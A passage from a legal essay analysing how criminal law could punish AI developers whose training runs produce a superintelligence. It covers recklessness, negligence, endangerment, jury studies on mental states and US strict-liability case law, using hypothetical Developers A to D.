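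However, every rival can say the same about B. If the argument worked for one company, it would work for all of them, and nobody would be guilty of creating a danger that they created together. A ban also weakens the argument's factual basis, since domestic rivals now face prison too, leaving only foreign ones. B could say that it is better for a careful company to win than a careless one, but it would then have to prove that it is unusually careful, which would be hard for a company that went ahead at 10%.

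These replies seem good enough to answer B's arguments in a debate, but in a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the risk was unjustifiable, and federal juries must be unanimous. One juror who thinks that curing cancer is worth the risk could prevent a conviction.

The last part of the definition asks whether B's conduct was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in its situation. If every leading company runs similar risks, B will say that its conduct was normal. Many people in the field are uneasy with that norm. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. But someone can want the whole industry to slow down without thinking it outrageous for one company to keep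 pace. Still, industry practice does not bind a court. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 civil case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none.

Legal scholar Paul Robinson's criticism of the Code explains this uncertainty. In *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, he argues that offenses of creating a risk should first make clear to people which risks the law prohibits, and only then address whether a particular violator deserves punishment. Statutes based on the Code usually skip the first step, so B would learn whether 10% was too much from a jury, after the run.

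A superintelligence statute could supply the missing rule by declaring that a substantial risk of superintelligence is unjustifiable unless a regulator has approved it in advance. B could then make its arguments about cancer and China to officials before the run. The offense would still be one of recklessness, because the prosecution would have to prove that B saw a substantial risk. But jurors would no longer have to decide whether the risk was justified, which is the question they are least able to judge.

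### The British definition

The leading case on recklessness in England and Wales is *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left them burning under a plastic dustbin. The fire spread and caused about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that the boys had not realized it might spread. The judge had to apply the test from *Caldwell* (1981), under which a person was reckless if he created an obvious risk and either gave it no thought or recognized it and went on (Crosby 2008, *Recklessness*). The jury convicted the boys, but the House of Lords allowed their appeal and overruled *Caldwell*. According to the law report in Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, it was "neither moral nor just" to convict someone based on what another person would have realized. Since then, recklessness in criminal damage has required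 awareness of the risk.

Section 8 of the ControlAI draft partly returns to *Caldwell*. It requires a substantial risk that the accused's activities "could develop, or facilitate the development of," a superintelligent system. The accused must also have either "proceeded despite" that risk or "failed to give due consideration" to it, in circumstances where a reasonable person would not have done so. The first alternative describes B, while the second requires no awareness and would be negligence under the Code.

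The section avoids the unfairness in the boys' case because its reasonable person has the same knowledge, expertise and resources as the accused, so the standard for a child would be lower than the standard for a leading AI company. Crosby argues for something similar. She thinks a test of pure awareness acquits people who could and should have seen a danger, and that courts should ask why they gave it no thought. As the High Court of Australia has noted, Lord Bingham in *R v G* rejected the worry that requiring awareness would let off people whom public policy would want convicted. Developer C, which has many experts but ran no tests, is a difficult case for his view.

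*Caldwell* also had a gap, which Crosby discusses. It did not obviously cover someone who thought about the risk and wrongly decided that there was none. In a 1986 case, a martial arts enthusiast broke a shop window while showing his friends how close he could kick to it. Magistrates acquitted him because he thought he had eliminated the risk, but the appeal court disagreed because he had only reduced it. Section 8 closes this gap with the word "due". C did consider the question, in a sense, but a belief that it never tested might not count as due consideration.

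In one respect, section 8 is harsher than the Code's negligence standard, which requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. Section 8 requires only that a reasonable person would have acted differently, yet its maximum sentence is life imprisonment. English law already allows life imprisonment for gross negligence manslaughter, but unlike section 8, that offence requires a death and exceptionally bad negligence.

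Two further rules make the prosecution's work easier. Section 8(2) presumes a substantial risk wherever the accused's activities have resulted in, or are "materially connected with", a material improvement in a precursor skill, such as hacking. Most new general-purpose models would trigger this presumption, so the prosecution would not need B's 10% estimate, and a company with a well-supported estimate of 0.01% would be treated the same way. The draft does not say whether the accused can rebut the presumption. The next rule, section 8(3), applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", so a court might conclude that the presumption in 8(2), which lacks those words, cannot be rebutted. English judges have to respect the presumption of innocence in human rights law, and they would probably avoid such a severe reading for a crime with a life sentence.

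Under section 8(3), breaking the precautions that the Home Secretary prescribes is enough to establish reckless disregard, if the breach happened at the time of the offense and has a material connection with the risk. A company that failed to filter its training data properly might therefore face either a fine under section 13 or the heaviest penalties in the bill. The company need not have known about the failure, so an engineer's mistake in a filtering program could be enough, unless the company produced evidence that it had taken care.

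A court must also consider any extra precautions the accused took, whether the risk was foreseeable, and any failure to act on warnings or test results. But it must ignore precautions designed to manage a superintelligence instead of preventing one. If B has a large team working on how to control a superintelligent system, that work would not count in its favor. The presumption of substantial risk would apply to Developer D's model, but D took the prescribed precautions and had no warnings, so a court would probably find that it gave the risk due consideration.

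The draft lets B argue from benefits because section 7(3), which bars a developer from citing the benefits it intended as a defense, covers only the intentional offense. Developer A could not defend itself by citing a cure for cancer, but B could argue that a reasonable company would have accepted the risk to find one. This may be an oversight, or the drafters may have thought that a test of reasonableness has to take benefits into account. Either way, the jury would still have to decide whether the hope of a cure justified the risk.

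Section 23 requires the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme for companies that discover they have created something by accident. The scheme must be in place within six months of the act becoming law, and is meant to stop fear of prosecution from discouraging reports of unintended results. To be protected, a company would have to show that it had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offense, so the scheme would suit D much better than C.

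### Negligence as a separate offense

A legislature that wants to convict C could do so openly by creating a negligence offense. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a statute based on the Code, says that jurors must ultimately "determine whether the behavior of the defendant should be condemned". They weigh the same factors as for recklessness, except whether the defendant was aware of the risk. Hall's case shows how close the two levels are. The jury convicted him of criminally negligent homicide, and he got 90 days in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*.

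Negligent discharge is the lowest of several graded offenses under the Clean Water Act, a misdemeanor with up to a year in prison for a first offense. Edward Hanousek supervised a rock-quarrying project beside a railroad in Alaska, where a contractor's backhoe operator hit an oil pipeline in 1994, spilling oil into the Skagway River. Hanousek was off duty at home, but prosecutors argued that he had failed to protect the pipe, and he received six months in prison. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that ordinary negligence was enough to convict, so the jury did not have to find a gross deviation from reasonable care. Justice Clarence Thomas, who wanted the Supreme Court to take the case, worried that the ruling exposed construction workers to prison for ordinary accidents.

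Negligence is appealing for AI because developers would no longer benefit from ignorance. C would have to ask what a reasonable developer would have found out, and the easiest way to answer would often be to run the test. The drawback is that nobody has built a superintelligence by mistake, whereas the risk of a backhoe breaking a pipeline was well known in 1994. Jurors would know that C's model had turned out to be superintelligent, so they might find the danger more obvious than it had looked beforehand.

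This table shows how each developer would fare if its run did produce a superintelligence.

| Developer | Recklessness under the Code | Negligence under the Code | Section 7 of the British draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which wants superintelligence | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty, provided the system it wants meets the British definition; otherwise probably guilty of reckless disregard |
| B, which saw a 10% risk | Guilty if the jury finds the risk unjustifiable | Guilty on the same condition | Guilty unless a reasonable developer would have gone ahead |
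| C, which never tested its belief | Not guilty, if jurors believe it | Guilty if its failure to see the risk was a gross deviation | Probably guilty, if a reasonable developer would have checked |
| D, which took every precaution | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty |

### Crimes of endangerment

If the offense requires a superintelligence to exist, B is guilty only if it happens to produce one. Endangerment crimes remove this element of luck by punishing the risk itself. Under section 211.2 of the Code, a person commits a misdemeanor if he recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury", even if nobody is hurt. If ten developers each ran B's risk, all ten would be guilty on the day they started, whether or not any of them produced a superintelligence.

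Many states have a version of this offense, so a prosecutor could in theory charge B today. The case would be very ambitious, because the prosecutor would have to prove that a training run may endanger people through a chain of events that has never happened. A conviction under the Code would carry a sentence of no more than a year. Section 211.2 does presume danger and recklessness when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, even if he thought it was unloaded. Section 8(3) of the British draft works in a similar way, but it can apply to a company that does not know it has broken a rule, while the Code's presumption applies only to someone who knows that he is pointing a gun.

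In *Endangering Humanity: An International Crime?* (2017), the political philosopher Catriona McKinnon proposed an endangerment crime called "postericide". A person would commit it by intentional or reckless conduct that is fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. The extinction need not happen, which is essential because there might be no court left afterwards. Her proposal accepts recklessness for what would be one of the gravest crimes in international law. However, the word "fit" is hard to apply to AI. Releasing an engineered plague is fairly clearly fit to wipe out humanity, but whether a training run with a 1% chance of doing so is fit to do it depends on the same disputed estimates discussed earlier.

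An expert panel convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation produced a more detailed model in 2021. It defined ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" committed with knowledge of a "substantial likelihood" of severe and either widespread or long-term environmental damage. The International Criminal Court normally requires awareness that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events, which is close to the Code's practical certainty. The panel thought the court's standard was too narrow. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the court's list of crimes in September 2024.

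The panel treated justification differently for lawful and unlawful acts. A lawful act is ecocide only if it is "wanton", meaning that the person recklessly disregarded damage clearly excessive in relation to the expected social and economic benefits. If the act is already unlawful, the benefits are not weighed. Applied to AI, a developer that trained a model without a required license could not defend itself by citing expected benefits such as cures, but a licensed developer could. That seems sensible, since the licensed developer has already had to persuade someone to grant the license. However, B's 10% might not be a "substantial likelihood", since "likelihood" suggests a higher probability than "risk" and the panel gave no number.

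### How blameworthy is recklessness?

The Supreme Court has recently treated recklessness as less blameworthy than purpose or knowledge, but blameworthy enough to punish. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man had sent a singer hundreds of unwelcome Facebook messages, some of them alarming, and a Colorado court had convicted him of stalking without asking whether he understood how they would sound. The justices held that the First Amendment requires prosecutors in such cases to prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker knew others could take his words as threats and sent them anyway. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, considered requiring more because free speech was at stake, but decided that recklessness was enough. She wrote that reckless people have done more than make a mistake, because they have consciously accepted a substantial risk of serious harm.

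*Borden* kept reckless assault from counting toward the 15-year minimum. Kagan's lead opinion distinguished people who direct force at somebody from people who pay too little attention to a danger. The decision interpreted the wording of one statute, so Congress can still attach long sentences to recklessness. But it would support a defense lawyer's argument that B should not get the same sentence as A.

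Prosecutors would answer that criminal law has long punished some recklessness as severely as intent. The Code counts a killing as murder if the killer was reckless under circumstances showing "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Malone was guilty of murder although he liked his friend and did not mean to hurt him. On that view, whether B deserves a 20-year sentence depends on how large the risk was and how little reason B had to take it.

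## Can jurors tell these mental states apart?

In experiments, lay people can usually tell deliberate harm from an accident, but they are much worse at telling knowledge from recklessness. That distinction matters most for Developer B, which saw a 10% risk and went ahead. People also seem readier to find a guilty mind when the harm is worse, which is worrying for a crime that some people associate with human extinction. No experiment reproduces a full trial, so these results are better evidence of jurors' initial judgments than of a jury's verdict.

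### Sorting the levels

*Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested the *Model Penal Code*'s assumption that ordinary people can tell its mental states apart. The researchers recruited 1,326 American adults online and gave them three-sentence stories about a man named John. In one story, John drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Across versions of each story, the researchers changed only the middle sentence, so that John wanted the harm, was practically certain of it, saw a substantial risk of it, was careless, or was as careful as he could be.

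In one experiment, 201 people matched the stories to the Code's definitions, which stayed on the screen. They were right about 88% of the blameless stories and 78% of the purposeful ones, but only 50% of the knowing, 48% of the negligent and 40% of the reckless ones. Guessing would have been right about 20% of the time. Nine criminal law professors sorted the stories with 84% accuracy, so the stories were not hopelessly unclear.

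Other participants rated how much punishment John deserved, from 0 to 9. They punished purpose the most, negligence less and blameless accidents the least, as the Code's drafters would have expected. But their ratings for knowledge and recklessness differed significantly in only six of the thirty sets of stories, and in one of those six they punished the reckless John more. Reading the definitions first made no real difference. Even the participants who sorted best did not clearly punish knowledge more than recklessness.

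Earlier studies had conflicting results. In 1992 a team at the University of Washington found that 46 students could reliably separate only the two extremes, intent and negligence. Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley found in the early 1990s that people assigned more liability to knowing offenders than to reckless ones. But their participants read every version of each story, which made the differences easy to notice. Real jurors hear about one defendant, although the lawyers may argue at length about which of two levels fits him.

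### Would better wording help?

The definitions might have caused part of the confusion. Shen and colleagues told participants that a reckless person "consciously disregards" a risk, while a knowing person is "aware" that harm is practically certain. "Disregards" sounds worse than "aware", though the knowing person has ignored a bigger risk.

In *The Language of Mens Rea* (2014), Ginther, Shen and colleagues revised the wording and ran the test again with more than 1,600 new participants. They removed "consciously disregards" from the definition and phrases such as "but chooses to ignore it" from the stories, along with wording that made the harm risked by the reckless John sound nearly certain. The new participants were significantly better at recognizing recklessness, but recklessness and knowledge were still by far the hardest levels to identify, and participants still did not punish the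 two differently. This suggests that people's difficulty is partly moral, because they don't think someone who is almost sure of causing harm is much worse than someone who knows he may well cause it.

The researchers also dropped the word "unjustified" from the definition of recklessness and wrote the stories so that John's reasons were plainly not good enough. That makes sense in an experiment about probability, but it meant participants didn't have to decide whether the risk was justified, which would be the hardest question at B's trial. B's jurors would probably find recklessness harder to judge than these participants did.

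In 2017 Vilares and colleagues published a brain-scanning experiment that tested whether knowledge and recklessness are different states of mind. Volunteers decided whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint, sometimes knowing that it held contraband and sometimes knowing only that it might. A computer model used the scans to predict, with high accuracy, which situation a volunteer was in, though its success depended on the size of the risk and how much the volunteer knew about it. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (Jones, Montague and Yaffe, 2020), by three members of the team, discusses the experiment's legal significance.

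The result supports the Code's drafters, since it suggests that the distinction exists even if jurors draw it badly. But a scan would not help at B's trial, because it records brain activity during the scan, and the jury would need to know what the executive thought months or years earlier, when he approved the run.

### What jurors do when the law says "knowingly"

The 2011 and 2014 experiments concerned future results, such as a crash. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) looked at existing facts, such as whether a bag contains drugs. Under a superintelligence law, the equivalent fact is whether a finished model is superintelligent, which the developer may or may not know when releasing it.

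The stories covered nine offenses, and at first the researchers described only the evidence, without saying what John was thinking. In one version, John's uncle, who is friendly with drug dealers, pays him $100 to take a duffel bag across the Mexican border and tells him with a wink that it is just coffee. Across the nine stories with this kind of suspicious evidence, 40% of answers were recklessness, 30% negligence and 28% knowledge. People agreed much more when John had plainly seen the facts, for example by opening the bag, and 81% then chose knowledge.

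The researchers then told participants what John was thinking and asked for a verdict. When the statute mentioned no mental state, 82% convicted John if he thought there was a good chance that the incriminating fact was true, and 88% convicted him if he knew it was. Fewer than half convicted him if the possibility had not occurred to him. These participants seemed to share the Code drafters' view that recklessness is normally the minimum for a crime.

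The researchers then added the word "knowingly" to the statute, in bold and with a definition. Surprisingly, 81% of participants still convicted the reckless John, almost the same share as before. In a final experiment, participants also classified John's state of mind after giving their verdict, and only 33% said that he knew. If they convicted him about as often as the earlier group did, nearly half of them both convicted him and said he lacked the knowledge the statute required.

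Suppose B finishes its model, thinks there is a good chance it is superintelligent, and releases it. B might well have a defense under a statute that punished only knowing release, but the experiment suggests that many jurors would start out wanting to convict. A legislature that chose the knowledge standard to protect developers like B might protect them less than it expected.

However, the researchers did not tell participants that the prosecution had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, and they expected this instruction to noticeably change the results. Participants also decided alone. If each of twelve jurors had an independent 81% chance of voting to convict, all twelve would agree to convict on the first ballot only about 8% of the time. More often, nine or ten would favor conviction, and the verdict would depend on whether they could persuade the others. In a real jury, a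 juror who disagreed could point to the word "knowingly" in the judge's instructions, but participants in the experiment had no fellow jurors to do this.

The results are also discouraging for C and D. When the researchers described evidence that should have made John suspicious, without saying whether it had, 36% of answers were that he knew or was aware of the risk. That fell to 21% when they said outright that he had not thought of it. Jurors at C's trial would have only the executive's testimony and the documents to judge this by. Developer D took every precaution, like the John whose uncle breaks into his car at night and hides cocaine under the spare tire. In stories of that kind, about a quarter of answers still put John at fault, usually for negligence.

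### Which levels the judge mentions

Jurors' understanding of "knowingly" also depends on what else the judge tells them. *Contrasting Guilty Minds* (Mott and Solomon, 2026) reports five studies from 2017, each with about 200 to 320 American participants. In four of them, a car thief flees the police at ninety miles an hour, crosses to the wrong side of a highway and kills another driver. The facts were the same for all participants, but some also heard about the next less culpable mental state.

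| Question | Judge mentions one level | Judge also mentions the level below |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best description of how he caused the death | 73% chose "knowingly" | 17% |
| Did he cause it knowingly? Did he cause it recklessly? | 58% said "knowingly" | 34% |
| The same questions, with legal definitions for only some participants | 54% said "knowingly" | 34% |
| Did he cause it knowingly? (no question about recklessness) | 57% said yes | 44% |
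| Did a racing driver cause a death recklessly? (negligence is the level below) | 66% said yes | 48% |

Giving participants the legal definitions made almost no difference, but mentioning recklessness had a large effect, even when participants weren't given the option of calling the thief reckless. They apparently interpreted "knowingly" more narrowly once they learned that the law had a separate word for taking a serious risk.

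Both sides therefore have reason to dispute the jury instructions before B's trial. If B were charged only with knowingly developing superintelligence, its lawyers would want the judge to explain that recklessness is different and not enough to convict, while the prosecutor might prefer that the judge define only knowledge. Mott and Solomon argue that mentioning the contrast brings jurors closer to what lawyers mean by the terms, but they acknowledge that their studies cannot show which instruction produces more accurate verdicts.

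They also expect a larger effect when jurors can convict of a lesser crime, because people tend to favor the middle option. A jury choosing between knowing development, reckless development and acquittal might therefore choose recklessness partly because it looks like a compromise. The studies included no deliberation, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain after jurors discussed a case for several days.

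Confusing knowledge with recklessness would do less harm under the 2026 bills than under many existing laws, because neither bill appears to set a higher maximum penalty for knowledge. The judge would still have to decide how blameworthy B was. In Colorado, by contrast, Shen and colleagues report that a knowing killing carries 16 to 48 years in prison, while a reckless one normally carries two to six years and can end in probation. If a superintelligence law copied that gap, a juror's uncertainty about the difference between "practically certain" and "substantial risk" could add decades to an executive's sentence.

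### Does a worse harm make the mind look guiltier?

In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new program. The chairman is told that the program will increase profits and harm the environment, and he says he doesn't care about the environment. Eighty-two percent said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the program would help the environment instead, and the chairman was just as indifferent, only 23 percent said he helped it intentionally.

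Developer B's executive is rather like the chairman, since he wants a better product and is indifferent to the side effect. Under a purpose requirement, B's defense depends on jurors accepting that foreseeing a result is different from aiming at it. Many jurors may not accept this distinction if the statute says "intentionally" and the judge does not define the word.

Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde surveyed a group of professional judges in 2017 and found that they too were more likely to call a side effect intentional the worse it was. This is a problem for the law, because the severity of a harm is not evidence that somebody wanted it.

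The study closest to B's case concerns an employer whose worker is electrocuted during an emergency repair. According to a 2014 article by Ginther and colleagues, Mueller, Solan and Darley varied how likely the employer thought the injury was. Even when he put the chance at 3%, 35% of participants who read the reckless version said he had acted intentionally. B's estimate was 10%, and the harm jurors would have in mind is far worse than one worker's injury. But the study was about civil liability, and participants were using "intentionally" in its everyday sense, not the Code's definition of purpose.

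The chairman and the employer are also the closest these experiments come to a corporate defendant. In the others, the accused is a single person, usually called John. A real case against B would involve a company whose knowledge is spread among hundreds of employees, and weeks of expert testimony about scaling predictions and test scores. If jurors found the technical evidence hard to follow, they might rely more on their feelings about the harm, or they might become more cautious about convicting. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

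Severity is tricky because it should affect some of the jurors' findings but not others. Under the rule in Nathan Hall's case, B's jurors would be right to consider human extinction when deciding whether the risk was substantial, but not when deciding whether the executive had noticed the risk or how likely he thought it was. Jurors who had heard for weeks that everyone might have died would have trouble keeping these questions apart.

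The opposite could also happen. In the employer study the worker was actually hurt, but at B's trial extinction would not have happened, so jurors might regard it as science fiction and acquit. C and D would be at greater risk of conviction if they were tried after a superintelligence had caused a smaller disaster, because jurors would know that the risk was real. Kneer and Skoczeń found in 2023 that people who learned that a harm had happened judged it to have been more probable beforehand, which made them more likely to find negligence.

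A judge could reduce these problems by asking the jury to decide first how likely the executive thought the harm was, and only then whether taking that risk was justified. American courts are usually reluctant to put separate questions like these to juries in criminal cases, so Congress might have to authorize it. Congress could instead choose an element that leaves jurors less to infer, such as the size of a training run. A computing budget the executive had signed would be fairly direct evidence of what the executive knew, much closer to John opening the bag and looking inside than to his uncle's wink.

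## Would courts accept a superintelligence offense that needs no guilty mind?

If Congress made developing superintelligence a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison but didn't specify a mental state, federal courts would probably require one anyway. Congress could still impose strict liability explicitly, though a prison sentence that long would invite a constitutional challenge. The question matters most to Developer D, which took every precaution and still produced a superintelligence, because D is clearly guilty only under strict liability.

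The American bill is apparently not silent, if Reason's account of it is right, but Congress often rewrites bills before passing them.

### Where crimes without a guilty mind came from

In 1849 a Connecticut court held that a tavernkeeper could be guilty of selling liquor to a habitual drunkard even if he did not know the customer was one. Massachusetts courts soon held the same for dealers who unknowingly sold adulterated milk. Justice Robert Jackson recounted this history for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Morissette v. United States* (1952) and traced the trend to the industrial revolution, when factories, faster traffic, crowded cities and mass-produced food allowed one careless business to hurt many people. Legislatures created new duties of care and enforced them with criminal penalties that did not depend on intent.

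The law professor Francis Sayre called these crimes "public welfare offenses" in a 1933 article. According to *Punishment Without Culpability*, Sayre thought they reflected a shift in criminal law from judging individual guilt toward prevention. Singer (1989) finds the name misleading at best, since the public's welfare is the reason for punishing any crime.

Small penalties made the new offenses easier to accept. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, upheld moderate fines for employers who broke labor rules unintentionally, but he left open whether the state could imprison them. Sayre thought crimes punishable by prison ordinarily required proof of guilty intent.

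The first major federal case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Balint* (1922). The accused had sold derivatives of opium and coca leaves without the official order form, and the indictment did not allege that they knew what they were selling. Chief Justice William Howard Taft held that it did not need to. In his view, Congress had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers and chosen to protect the buyers. He also reasoned that sellers could find out what their goods were, and that prosecutors would have trouble proving what a seller knew. The justices heard only the government's side because no lawyer appeared for the accused.

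In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president over shipments of misbranded and adulterated drugs. Justice Felix Frankfurter admitted that a law requiring no guilty mind could cause hardship, but he thought Congress could place the risk on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". The Court developed this idea for executives in *United States v. Park* (1975).

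In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that people charged with possessing unregistered hand grenades knew the grenades were unregistered. Justice William Douglas wrote that hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that possessing grenades is "not an innocent act". Justice William Brennan agreed with the result but analyzed the offense one element at a time, as the *Model Penal Code* does. He pointed out that the prosecution still had to prove the accused knew the objects were grenades.

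Two months later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp* (1971). The company had shipped sulfuric acid without listing it as a corrosive liquid, and the statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates" the shipping regulations. Douglas held that the company had to know it was shipping acid but did not have to know about the regulation, because anyone who handles dangerous materials should expect rules. A shipper who honestly thought the acid was distilled water would be innocent. Douglas added that punishing people who did not know the rules for pencils, dental floss or paper clips might violate due process.

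These decisions help a prosecutor less than the phrase "strict liability" suggests, because the defendants knew they had grenades or acid, while D did not know it had a superintelligence.

### The presumption of a guilty mind

Morissette, a Michigan scrap iron collector, took three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings from an Air Force bombing range in broad daylight and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge would not let his lawyer argue this to the jury. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction. Justice Jackson explained that theft had always required a guilty intent, so Congress did not remove that requirement by failing to mention it.

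Jackson added that a statute's silence about mental state might mean something different in an offense "new to general law". A prosecutor would cite this, since developing superintelligence does not derive from any traditional crime. But the Court has since applied the presumption of a guilty mind to newer crimes, including the food stamp offense in *Liparota*.

The most important case for AI developers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994). Federal agents found an AR-15 rifle in Staples's home. Somebody had filed down a metal stop and fitted parts from a military M-16, and the rifle fired automatically when the agents tested it. Staples said it had never done so while he had it. Prosecutors charged him under the same statute as the people with the grenades, and he faced up to ten years in prison. The trial judge told the jurors that Staples only needed to know that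 he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be regulated.

The justices reversed, seven to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Staples had to know the rifle could fire automatically. He reasoned that about half of American homes contained a gun and that owning one was usually innocent, so owners had no reason to check for special rules just because guns are dangerous. He worried that someone could inherit a rifle, leave it in the attic and go to prison because worn parts made it fire automatically. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, replied that this rifle could easily be converted into a machine gun, and that the jury had found it dangerous enough to alert Staples that it was likely to be regulated.

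In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), two doctors had been convicted of prescribing drugs illegally. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly or intentionally" distributed controlled substances, "except as authorized". The U.S. Supreme Court held that, once a doctor produces evidence of authorization, prosecutors must prove that he knew or intended that his prescriptions were unauthorized. The government had wanted to ask whether the doctor made an objectively reasonable effort to follow medical standards. Justice Stephen Breyer rejected this because guilt would then depend on the mind of a hypothetical "reasonable" doctor.

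| Case | What the accused said they did not know | Did prosecutors have to prove they knew it? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Balint* (1922) | That the goods were narcotics | No | 5 years |
| *Dotterweich* (1943) | That the drugs were misbranded or adulterated | No | 1 year |
| *Morissette* (1952) | That the casings still belonged to the Air Force | Yes | 1 year |
| *Freed* (1971) | That the grenades were unregistered | No | 10 years |
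| *International Minerals* (1971) | That a regulation covered the shipment | No | 1 year |
| *Staples* (1994) | That the rifle could fire automatically | Yes | 10 years |
| *Ruan* (2022) | That the prescriptions were unauthorized | Yes | 20 years, for the most tightly controlled prescription drugs |

### Is frontier training more like a grenade or a rifle?

Courts have no fixed formula for deciding whether an offense can do without a guilty mind. As an appeals judge in 1960, Harry Blackmun listed five considerations, including whether the penalty is small and whether a conviction "gravely besmirches" the accused. But according to the textbook chapter *General Principles*, judges apply such lists so unevenly that it is often hard to predict when they will accept strict liability. Four considerations stand out in the Supreme Court's decisions: how dangerous the item is, whether people should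 expect it to be strictly regulated, how much innocent conduct the law would punish, and how severe the penalty is.

The danger of superintelligence helps the prosecution, at least at first. If a superintelligence could kill everyone, it is far more dangerous than a grenade. Developers have said as much, and the sponsors of one U.S. Senate bill quoted Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon".

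The difficulty is choosing the category that is supposed to warn the defendant. Grenades and machine guns are both dangerous, but the question in *Staples* was whether the larger category of guns was enough to warn the owner. Developer B knows that it is training a large AI model. Most large models so far have been useful products for office work and programming, so "large AI models" is a category more like guns. "Superintelligence" is more like grenades, but B does not know before the training run that it is making a superintelligence.

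Notice depends on who the accused is. A leading AI company has lawyers who follow legislation, so it could hardly claim surprise that its work was regulated once Congress had passed a ban. It is more like the chemical company than like Staples. But the offense would apply to any "person or entity", which includes a graduate student who modifies a freely available model. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting in *International Minerals*, worried similarly about someone who ships a regulated package once in a lifetime.

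When Casar announced the American bill, he said that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". Defense lawyers could use this remark, because people do not usually expect strict criminal regulation of something so lightly regulated. Several years of licensing would weaken this argument but might not defeat it. Thomas observed that the Court required knowledge in *Liparota* even though Congress regulated food stamps heavily.

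The third consideration, innocent conduct, hurts the prosecution most. Thomas gave the example of a law against driving a car with a faulty emissions system. He doubted that Congress would want to imprison an owner whose car began to exceed the limit between inspections without his knowledge. Developer D, whose tests gave no warning, is in almost the same position.

Breyer's reasoning in *Ruan* also applies to B and D. Prescribing drugs is useful work, but the legal standard was vague, and a doctor whose prescriptions came close to the legal limit might stop treating patients who needed help if an honest mistake could mean prison. Breyer thought a strong mental state requirement reduced this "overdeterrence". Training AI models is also useful work, and a standard such as "exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains" is at least as vague as "legitimate medical purpose".

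*Ruan* is again the best guide on severity. The Court described the offenses outside the presumption as regulatory or public-welfare offenses with "only minor penalties", and a 20-year maximum is not minor. Prosecutors could point out that *Balint* and *Freed* both involved felonies, but neither offense had a maximum sentence close to that.

Courts sometimes accept long sentences without requiring a mental state for every element of the crime. In *United States v. Burwell* (2012), the D.C. Circuit held that prosecutors did not have to prove a bank robber knew his gun could fire automatically, even though his sentence was much longer because it was a machine gun. Robbing a bank with any gun is a serious crime, so the rule put no innocent person at risk. In *USA v. Richard Marschall* (2023), the Ninth Circuit upheld a felony conviction for shipping misbranded drugs without requiring proof that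 Marschall knew they were misbranded. The court called the case unusual and ruled this way partly because the felony applied only to people with an earlier conviction, who had already been warned.

These cases would help a prosecutor if D had knowingly done something illegal on the way to superintelligence, such as starting a run without a required license, but not if D's run was lawful apart from its result.

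On balance, training a frontier model is more like owning a rifle than possessing a grenade, so a federal court would probably require proof of the defendant's mental state regarding the superintelligence itself. The comparison would change if the law targeted something that no ordinary developer does, such as training a system to resist shutdown.

Judges who read a mental state into the statute would probably require knowledge, as in *Staples*, though *Counterman* shows that they sometimes settle for recklessness. A knowledge requirement would protect D, but it would also protect B, with its 10% estimate. Legislators who left out the mental state to make convictions easier could therefore make them much harder.

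### If Congress asked for strict liability in plain words

Thomas wrote in *Staples* that Congress could explicitly remove the mental state requirement from the gun offense. Taft had rejected the argument that punishing people who do not know the relevant facts violates due process. The Constitution therefore sets only loose limits. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned a woman's conviction for failing to register with the Los Angeles police as a convicted felon, because nothing had alerted her to that duty.

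Lower courts have disagreed about how severe the penalty can be for an offense that requires no guilty mind. In *United States v. Wulff* (1985), the Sixth Circuit held that a felony of selling protected birds violated due process because it required no mental state, carried up to two years in prison and brought the stigma of a felony conviction. The Third Circuit upheld the same provision a year later, and Congress then added the word "knowingly". *Punishment Without Culpability* describes the Supreme Court's enforcement of the principle as "incomplete and haphazard".

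A 20-year strict-liability offense would test this unsettled law with a sentence ten times as long as the one in *Wulff*. An AI company would struggle to argue that it lacked notice of a widely publicized ban, so its best argument would be that no legislature may treat a careful developer as a serious criminal. I doubt the Supreme Court would adopt that as a general rule, since many states have long punished sex with a minor severely even when the accused reasonably believed the minor was an adult. But the justices would have a strong reason to interpret any ambiguity in the statute in the defendant's favor.

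### The English approach

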